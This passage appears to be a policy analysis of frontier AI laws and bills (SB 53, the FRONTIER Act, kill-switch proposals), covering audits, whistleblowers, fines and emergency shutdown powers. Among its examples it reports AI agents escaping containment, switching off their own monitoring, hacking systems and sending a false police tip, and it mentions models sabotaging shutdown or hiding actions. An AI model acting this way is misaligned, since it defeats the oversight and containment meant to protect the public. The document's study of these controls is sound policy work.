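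Having the government assign assessors is the most direct solution, and Representative Trahan's November revision would be a natural place to require this. Lau and colleagues and Broadband Breakfast both describe that revision, but neither mentions a change in who chooses the assessor. Under government assignment, an Under Secretary close to the industry could assign the most lenient assessors to favoured companies. A public lottery among qualified IVOs would leave less room for such favouritism than case-by-case selection.

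Even an independent assessor may achieve little if the developer can ignore the findings. Miranda Bogen, chief technologist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, said outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A paper she co-wrote warns of capture, in which the industry gains influence over its overseers, and of "regulatory moats", rules that only established companies can afford to follow.

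### Whistleblowers

An auditor sees only what it asks for, and employees may know about problems it wouldn't think to ask about, such as a bad test result that an engineer watched a colleague delete.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for making a protected disclosure or use a contract to prevent one. The employee must have reasonable cause, though not proof, to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53.

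Covered employees can report a problem to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a supervisor, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct it. SB 53 does not protect leaks to journalists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and normally brief officers and directors on the reports every quarter. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

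Most of a developer's staff are not covered employees under SB 53. Suppose a salesperson learns that the company skipped a test promised in its framework and reports it. SB 53's whistleblower protection would not apply, but California's general whistleblower law probably would, because skipping the test broke the law. If the salesperson instead reports a dangerous practice that the framework allows, the general law may not help, because the company has not broken any law. Alder's staff would be in this position if they reported concerns about its weak plan.

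The danger test can also be hard for covered employees to meet, because early warnings are almost always less specific than reports written after the damage. If a safety researcher had taken OpenAI's logs of irregular activity to the Attorney General in May, before the attack on Hugging Face, they would have needed reasonable cause to believe there was either a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

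SB 53's whistleblower protections also exclude contractors. SB 1047 would have covered them, along with unpaid advisers who worked on risk. Developers use outside specialists to test whether models help with weapons or hacking. If one of these specialists reported a dangerous result to the state and the company ended the contract in response, the specialist would have no retaliation claim under SB 53. A federal trade-secrets law protects anyone, including a contractor, who confidentially gives secrets to officials to report a suspected violation of the law, but it would not restore the contract.

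New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law fills much of the gap by protecting reports of suspected lawbreaking and of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. That law is broader than SB 53 in that it covers former employees and many individual contractors. Illinois's SB 315 has its own protections and, like California's law, requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights and provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Utah's failed HB 286 would have given whistleblowers a right to sue, as Broadband Breakfast reported.

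The sponsors dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections from the FRONTIER Act. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025 that would cover contractors as well as employees. Its protections would suit the IVO scheme, because the person who most needs them might work for an IVO. An IVO can refer a developer's violations to the Attorney General, but if it keeps quiet for fear of losing a client, the FRONTIER Act does not protect an analyst there who speaks up.

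## Whether disclosure changes what developers do

Audits, incident reports and whistleblowers all produce information. For that information to make a model safer, four steps have to succeed:

1. The developer publishes accurate information.
2. Somebody who could act on it reads and understands it.
3. That reader can reward or punish the developer.
4. The developer responds by changing its conduct as well as its documents.

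If each of the four steps had a 70% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, all four would succeed about 24% of the time. The 70% is invented to illustrate how a disclosure law can fail even though no single step looks hopeless.

### Who could act on the information

SB 53 bans materially false statements, but nobody routinely checks what developers publish. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argued that the law "merely provides disclosure of intent". That description doesn't quite fit transparency reports, in which large developers must summarise their actual risk assessments, but it fits the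 frameworks. A promise to apply "appropriate safeguards" can hardly be inaccurate, whereas an inspector can find that a factory that reported releasing 40 tonnes of benzene actually released 60.

Customers have little reason to act on disclosures about catastrophic risk. Diners avoid a dirty kitchen because they could get ill themselves. If a law firm buys a model to draft contracts, and the model could also help a stranger make a weapon, the firm bears only a tiny share of the danger, and buying a different model would barely reduce it. Customers do care about leaks of their own data and agents that damage their own systems. Attorney General Bonta has defended AB 2013, the training-data law, by saying it will "help consumers decide" between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). That argument is more plausible for disclosures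 about training data than for disclosures about bioweapons risk.

Investors have more influence, since frontier developers constantly need money for chips. But a shareholder who puts in $1 billion can lose only $1 billion, even if a catastrophe costs the public a thousand times that. Investors will therefore worry about catastrophic risk mainly because it could lead to lawsuits, bans and lost contracts.

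Insurers seem better suited than other readers to act on developers' disclosures, because they employ specialists, pay for losses and can refuse to cover a client without good safeguards. Fire insurers did a lot to spread sprinklers through American factories this way. But frontier AI has no comparable record of losses, and an insurer that can't price the risk of a catastrophe can exclude it from the policy. SB 53 does not require developers to carry insurance.

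Courts can order a developer to pay, stop what it is doing, or hand over unpublished records. But they act only when somebody sues, often after the harm has happened, and the plaintiff has to show that the developer broke a legal duty. A published framework helps by giving the plaintiff a written promise to compare with the developer's conduct.

Legislators may be the most important readers of developers' disclosures. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a response to a dilemma in which acting too early could entrench bad policies and acting too late could leave the public exposed. The law is meant to produce evidence for later rules. On this view, disclosure could succeed even if no developer responded to it voluntarily, as long as a legislature acted on what was disclosed.

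After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and the incidents that followed, a bipartisan group of attorneys general urged Congress to act, and Governor Newsom ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents and signed two safety bills, as CBS News reported. But officials learned about the break-in because OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to go public, not through SB 53, which in the state's view did not require OpenAI to report it.

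Supporters of disclosure laws sometimes overlook the steps needed to get from disclosure to a remedy. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes this gap in the history of AB 2013. A legislative committee expected data transparency to help reduce bias and false outputs and to ease privacy and copyright problems, but publishing a summary of the data does not fix any of them.

### Evidence from factories, restaurants, hospitals and mines

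Older disclosure laws offer better evidence than AI does, because researchers have had decades to study them.

In 1986, Congress required factories to report each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. The reports went into a database called the Toxics Release Inventory. The law set no limits on releases, but reported releases of the originally listed chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that publicly traded companies in the data lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out in June 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

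All four steps appear to have worked, but the factories supplied the numbers themselves. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the readings did not always show the large drops that factories reported. The law also applied to the whole country at once, and Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, so it is hard to tell how much of the real decline disclosure caused.

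Restaurant hygiene grades were long the standard example of disclosure that worked. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post the letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared the county with the rest of California and found that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

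Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader retested the finding on illness in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), using more hospital data and a separate set of illness reports, and it did not hold. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before grading began, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. The same test showed a similar apparent effect in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Restaurants may still have become cleaner, but higher inspection scores are weak evidence that fewer customers got sick.

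Heart surgery shows how doctors can improve a published score by avoiding difficult cases. Around 1990, New York began publishing death rates for bypass operations, adjusted for how ill the patients were. *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan et al., 1994) reported that the adjusted rate fell 41%, from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove et al., 2003) compared elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania, which had a similar scheme, with those in other states. It found that surgery had shifted towards healthier patients and that sicker patients had worse outcomes. The risk adjustment was evidently too crude to stop doctors from improving their figures this way.

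Jonathan Kolstad's *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* (2013) reports a more encouraging result from the same field. Pennsylvania's surgeons responded about four times as strongly to learning how they compared with their peers as they did to the effect on demand for their services.

Mining provides the best evidence that disclosure can improve safety. Since 2010, mine owners that file reports with the SEC, the US financial regulator, have had to include their mines' safety records. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Hans Christensen and colleagues, 2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not file such reports. Safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13%, though productivity also fell somewhat. The records were already on a government website, so the change came from bringing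 them to the attention of investors and the executives who sign the accounts.

Disclosure worked best when companies had to publish a number that outsiders could compare and check, when the number covered events common enough to count, and when somebody with influence would see it. Frontier AI meets the last condition fairly well because it has only a handful of developers, journalists follow them closely, and their engineers can easily find jobs elsewhere. Kolstad's finding suggests that those engineers may respond to an unflattering comparison even if customers never see it.

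Frontier AI disclosures are hard to compare because developers use different tests and thresholds, so readers can't rank developers as they could rank factories by tonnes of benzene emitted. A developer can also improve its published results by choosing easier tests or trying less hard to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, much as a surgeon can by avoiding difficult patients. And catastrophes are too rare for their number to show whether disclosure works. If disclosure cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the chance of a decade without one would rise only from about 82% to 90%, so ten years without a catastrophe would be very weak evidence that disclosure had helped.

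Counts of less serious events are AI's closest equivalent to a mine's injury record. A developer could report how many times per million sessions its agents left a test environment or entered someone else's systems. The mining result suggests putting those figures in financial reports, where directors would have to read them. An auditor would need to check that a low figure was not simply the result of poor monitoring.

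### What the AI indices measure

Two regular scorecards track AI companies. The first, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their leading models, from training data to economic impact. The average score fell from 58 the year before to 40 in the most recent edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies were most secretive about their training data and computing power.

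The average scores are not directly comparable, because the researchers changed the criteria in 2025 and scored some companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, for the first time. But individual companies' scores also fell sharply, with Meta's going from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Stanford University (2025) described three clusters among the 13 companies, with scores around 75, 35 and 15.

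The spread in scores suggests that customers and investors were not rewarding openness, since the companies near the bottom would otherwise have had a reason to catch up. Stanford HAI concluded that transparency depended mainly on how much each company chose to prioritise it, with little sign of industry-wide incentives. The scores predate SB 53, so the index provides a baseline for the law but no evidence of its effect. The index also shows why a mandate could matter even when companies already publish plenty, because without one they can stop whenever they like.

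The second scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades safety practices as well as disclosure. For the July edition, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June, five months after SB 53 took effect. The table compares the five American companies' scores with their scores a year earlier in the *AI Safety Index* (2025). Scores use the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0.

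| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| Average | 1.76 | 1.78 |

The average grade barely changed in the year when California enacted and began to enforce the first frontier AI law. Small differences between editions mean little, because the institute added indicators and the grades are matters of opinion. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and one of the seven reviewers founded Encode, the group that sponsored SB 53. If anything, one might expect that reviewer to look for signs that the law was working.

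The index found that all five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. The reviewers judged that these frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides. Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

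### What SB 53 itself changed

Much of what SB 53 requires was common practice before it passed. Twelve developers published safety frameworks after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, and the leading laboratories already issued system cards. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a developer whose system cards contained the required information would already comply with that part of the law. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said the companies covered "are basically already doing these things", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025). The legislature acted anyway because, in its view, not every developer's reporting was "consistent and sufficient", as quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026).

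Counting frameworks before and after the law would therefore credit it with documents that already existed. A better test is whether the frameworks became more demanding. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline from just before SB 53 took effect. It scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

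Some of that gap exists because the field is young. But a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The frameworks lost points for phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" around big decisions like pausing development. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the documents were better suited to companies' internal planning than to outside accountability.

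Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of these plans from seven developers and checked whether each company's own announcement or changelog described what had changed. Three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Where a company had published an account of the revision, 64% of all material changes were "silent", meaning that the account did not identify both the commitment and how it had changed. The figure was 30% under a more lenient test, which required the account to name only the general area of the change. Under the stricter test, weakenings were silent more often (70%) than strengthenings (52%).

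Google DeepMind's framework is a small example. It had described a dangerous level of AI research ability as one that substantially accelerated progress, "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020 to 2024. The new version removed the number and the dates, while the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required developers to justify any material change to their policies. The strict silent rate was 60% for revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% for those completed after. With only three revisions in the earlier group and five in the later one, that difference could easily be chance. Zhu also relied on language models for most of the coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. The safest reading is that the requirement produced no visible improvement. A company can explain why it loosened its policy without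 listing the promises it dropped, which SB 53 does not require.

Zhu counted 44 material changes to xAI's framework between December 2025 and June 2026, 24 of which weakened or removed commitments. He found no explanation for the revision. If xAI was a large frontier developer at the time and published no justification elsewhere, it is hard to see how it met its duty under SB 53. Zhu does not accuse the company of breaking the law, and his definition of a material change may differ from the one a court would adopt.

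California's SB 53 has probably changed some of what developers do. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, and its promise to justify updates within 30 days closely follows the law's wording. Developers must now send California summaries of risks from internal use of their models, which they previously had no general duty to give anyone. A company also can no longer drop its framework altogether without breaking the law.

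Because Anthropic's compliance framework is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its best-known safety plan, the company can loosen the policy without changing the framework. Its largest revision of the policy, in 2026, made 86 material changes. If California can enforce only the framework, some of the promises that earned the company its reputation may remain voluntary. Readers also can't check how the framework has changed, because Anthropic withdrew the three earlier versions.

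### What a fine costs

Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. $65 billion a year is about $124,000 a minute, and the table uses that rate to convert the maximum fines into time. For comparison, it includes the vetoed SB 1047, which would have allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

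| Penalty | Amount | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York or Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | 24 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting 30 days | $30 million | 4 hours |
| SB 1047, first violation, if computing cost $1 billion | $100 million | 13.5 hours |

These comparisons use revenue rather than profit, so they slightly overstate the companies' ability to pay. They also depend on company size. A developer just above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold would need about 17.5 hours to bring in $1 million.

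Deterrence depends on how the fine compares with the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose that skipping a promised test lets the $65 billion company release a model two weeks early, and that the head start is worth 1% of its revenue over those weeks, or $25 million. If the state has an even chance of catching the violation, the expected fine under SB 53 is $500,000. At those odds, the maximum fine would have to be $50 million to cancel out the gain. Even if detection were certain, SB 53's $1 million maximum wouldn't deter a company that cared only about money.

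SB 53 limits the fine for each violation but does not explain how to count violations, which gives the state some discretion over the total. A false statement that stays online for 30 days might be one violation or 30. The FRONTIER Act removes this ambiguity by setting fines for each day, so the total would grow for as long as the developer refused to publish.

### Lawsuits, injunctions and reputation

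Defenders of disclosure can reply that developers have stronger incentives than fines to follow their published plans. A developer that breaks its plan also risks lawsuits, court orders, bad publicity and stricter laws, any of which could cost it far more than a $1 million fine.

California's suit against OpenAI shows how a state can use a developer's public statements against it in court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* compares OpenAI's public assurances about secure testing with its alleged conduct and calls the assurances misleading. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. The state wants injunctions, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance'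 Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

A limit of $2,500 per violation is far lower than SB 53's $1 million, but the number of violations can be very large. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The court counted roughly 240,000 deceptive communications at $1,250 each.

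The maximum penalty for OpenAI would depend just as much on how a court counts violations. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. If a court counted each of 80 episodes as a violation, the combined maximum for the two named defendants would be $400,000. If it instead found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted each person as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

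An injunction could cost even more. If a new model brought in a tenth of the revenue of the company that makes $65 billion a year, a one-month delay would cost about $540 million. Private groups can ask for injunctions too. On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, under the same unfair competition law. The suit seeks to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). A court may well refuse such an ambitious request, but even a weak case can force a company to hand over internal records.

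Neither suit relies much on the new disclosure laws so far. The opening of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws largely on news reports, including reports of an agent that tried to hack a university library and another that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The Attorney General obtained some information by subpoena and complains that OpenAI withheld much more. In both cases, the threat to the developer comes from general consumer law combined with journalism and the company's own statements.

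Concern for its reputation may have changed OpenAI's behavior faster than either suit. OpenAI says that since the July attack it has strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from instructions, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Outsiders can't easily confirm how much safer its testing is, but the company is clearly responding to something other than so small a fine.

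Publicity harms the companies that disclose. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly reported that their models had escaped containment, and that the other companies' silence did not mean it had never happened to them. The Attorney General's suit cites OpenAI's admission in October that its agents could switch off their monitoring. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. Lawyers at other companies will have noticed that the state used OpenAI's disclosure against it. Requiring every developer to report such incidents would make silence much less attractive.

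## Powers to correct, delay or stop development

A developer can report every incident accurately and still keep running the model that caused it. Substantive controls would limit the developer's control over that decision. The table lists four kinds, from weakest to strongest, none of which is in any American frontier AI law yet.

| Control | Where it appears | What officials can do | When they can do it |
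|---|---|---|---|
| Duty not to release a dangerous model | SB 1047 (vetoed); RAISE Act before its amendment | Sue the developer | When they learn of a breach |
| Corrective order | FRONTIER Act, November revision | Require a specific fix | When they find a deficiency |
| Emergency order | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Suspend or restrict a model | When catastrophic risk is imminent |
| Approval before deployment | S. 5616 (2024) | Refuse a release | Before customers get the model |

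### A duty not to release a dangerous model

SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, meaning roughly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It would also have barred them from using such a model internally, except to train or test it. The bill would have required outside safety audits, a "kill switch" and clearer liability for harm, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

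New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025. The original RAISE Act prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with legislators, who then replaced most of the text with duties modelled on SB 53. They deleted the release ban and cut the maximum fine for a repeat violation from $30 million to $3 million.

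These bans left the developer to judge first whether a risk was unreasonable. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a release, but would have had to find out about the danger and persuade a judge that the risk was unreasonable. Few judges would hesitate if tests showed that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen and the developer had skipped a $5 million filter that would have blocked nearly all such requests. But if the developer had installed the filter and one request in a hundred still got through, the two sides could argue for years about whether the remaining risk was reasonable.

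SB 1047's ban would still have covered conduct that SB 53 permits. Alder, the hypothetical developer whose safety plan contained no score that would stop a release, complies with SB 53 by following its plan. Under SB 1047, it could have followed the same plan and still broken the law.

### Orders to fix a deficiency

A corrective order would let an official require a developer to repair a specified weakness before anyone faces imminent danger, and the model could stay in use during the repair. Aviation regulators routinely issue such orders, called airworthiness directives, which require airlines to inspect or replace a part by a set date. They ground aircraft only when a defect makes it too dangerous to keep flying until the repair.

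The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no clear equivalent. A very large developer must respond to its licensed verifier's recommendations, but it could reply that it intends to do very little. The Under Secretary of Commerce could then order another assessment. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". That phrase might support compulsory corrections, but it appears in a list of rules about verifiers, so a developer would have good grounds to challenge such corrections.

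Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the verifier model, noticed the omission when the sponsors introduced the bill and asked them to give the government tools to make companies close known gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent." Representative Trahan's November revision takes up the idea of corrective orders. Without the full text, it is unclear what would justify an order, how quickly a developer would have to comply, or how it could appeal.

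Lawmakers could also close the gap by writing the correction into the statute. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed for the FRONTIER Act to include language on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). A fixed rule would apply to every developer without an official having to find a fault first. But engineers learn how models escape by watching them do it, and Congress would struggle to keep a technical rule up to date.

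### How section 8 would work

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use. An order could be much narrower than a shutdown, such as one that lets a developer keep selling a model as a writing assistant but bars the model from running code unsupervised, or one that allows internal use only on machines without internet access.

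The Secretary must first issue a provisional order, which requires a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Before that, the developer normally gets notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to allow this. The order takes effect when the Secretary serves it.

The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The safeguard is limited because the Secretary makes the final decision and can choose the hearing officer.

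A provisional order lapses after 45 days or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first. A developer that requests a hearing the day after receiving the order should have a decision by day 31, and the order would lapse by day 38 unless the Secretary replaced it with a final one. The Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

A final order requires a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the order also requires a technical assessment that applies them. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but does not need that official's agreement. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times but must make a new finding each time.

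Every order must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any corrective action that would remove the danger. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets the conditions or the risk is no longer imminent, and must answer a developer's request to lift it within 14 days. Congress receives a copy of each order within three days. The public sees only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions.

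Until the Secretary issues a final order, courts may review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. Once the order is final, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within 10 days. Filing the suit does not suspend the order, and the court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

This delay matters because the key definition is ambiguous. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A model that might foreseeably help someone build a weapon in five years could be said to present such a risk today, because the risk exists before any harm occurs. On that reading, the word "imminent" adds almost nothing. The better reading is that the catastrophe itself must be close. The summary from the Office of Rep.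 Lori Trahan supports this reading because it says the Secretary must lift an order once "the risk has passed". But a Secretary who preferred the broad reading could act on it for up to 45 days before a court could reject it.

An order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid it by fine-tuning the model and changing the name. The order binds the developer's affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them. It would not bind an unconnected rival that had copied the model's answers.

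Violating an order carries a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. At the company with $65 billion in annual revenue, a model responsible for a tenth of that brings in about $17.8 million a day, so the company could pay the maximum daily fine for one violation and keep $7.8 million of that day's sales. The other penalties are harder to treat as a business expense. The Attorney General can obtain an injunction without the usual proof of irreparable harm, and anyone who willfully violates an order faces up to 10 years in prison.

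### Other ways to design an emergency power

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that companies would have to maintain the technical ability to restrict a model, disable particular capabilities or shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take these steps, starting with milder measures where those were enough.

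Its triggers are much easier to meet than section 8's. An order could follow if a model sabotaged a shutdown instruction, hid its actions from monitoring or pursued a goal its developer never intended, even if nobody was hurt. If unintended conduct did cause harm, 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage would be enough. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

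Anthropic proposed a narrower power in a draft bill it circulated in October. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model but could not suspend one itself, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft's harm thresholds are close to those in section 8. A judge is less likely than a political appointee to punish a company for its politics, but the government would first have to prepare a case, and a judge has no technical staff to help assess it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

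The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published only an outline, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Much in Section 8 depends on wording still to be written, such as who makes the finding, how long an order lasts and when a court can intervene.

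### Approval before deployment

The strongest control requires a developer to submit its model to the government before customers can use it. In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues proposed one version in the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

Under S. 5616, a new office in the Commerce Department would have designed a test for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The developer would run the test, send in the results and give notice that it wanted to release the model. The head of the office could then review the model for up to 90 days and prohibit its release if the developer had not done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Strictly speaking, this is a veto, because the office could choose not to review a model.

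A developer that received a refusal could fix the problem and request a second 90-day review, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have another 90 days to decide. With five days for notice of each result, a model that failed its first review and passed its second could be released more than six months late. That is a long delay in an industry where a competitor may surpass a leading model within weeks.

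S. 5616 had two large gaps. It covered only models that left the developer's custody, so a company could use a dangerous model internally without approval. The office also could not require tests for loss of control unless the danger was one of the listed weapons or cyber risks.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's 2025 Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would cover more risks than S. 5616. The Energy Department would test models for loss of control and "scheming behavior" as well as misuse, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to provide code, training data and model weights on request, and could not release a model without complying. It appears that they would have to take part in the programme but not pass the tests. If so, a developer that cooperated fully could release a model despite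 an alarming result, which would make this bill weaker than S. 5616.

Under a proposed California initiative, a commission could delay planned expansions of a company's AI capabilities in limited circumstances, and issue or revoke annual certifications, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office. Depending on how the commission defined an expansion, official review could begin during a model's development instead of at its release.

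### California's recommendations of November 2026

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but in September 2026 he asked state agencies to reconsider some of its main ideas, including the kill switch. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom presented on 18 November, combines several of the controls described above.

Random Length News reports that the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed verifiers would do the testing and send regulators their unredacted findings. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report recommends that the state consider assigning verifiers to companies. That would address much of the problem of auditors depending on developers for work. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that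 auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

The report also recommends an emergency shutdown power for cases where a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence that a catastrophe was imminent or that people were at serious risk of losing control of the model. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. After each order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance.

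California's version requires stronger evidence than section 8 but accepts loss of control as a reason in itself. It also lets a developer seek a temporary injunction immediately, which seems a better balance than keeping courts out for up to 45 days. A judge can block a baseless order within days but is unlikely to block one supported by compelling evidence.

Another recommendation would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. A cap would restrict the development process without anyone first showing that a particular model was dangerous. This is the most ambitious part of the report and probably the hardest to enforce, since almost every engineer at a frontier company now uses AI to write code and officials would have to decide how much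 of that assistance to allow.

None of this binds anyone yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and any that pass will probably go to the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra.

### Voluntary arrangements and the suspension of June 2026

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give federal agencies access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before wider release. Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* reports that an earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days. Agencies choose the models using classified measures of cyber capability, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval. If officials discovered a serious danger during the access period, they could ask the developer to delay release, but the order would give them no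 power to require it.

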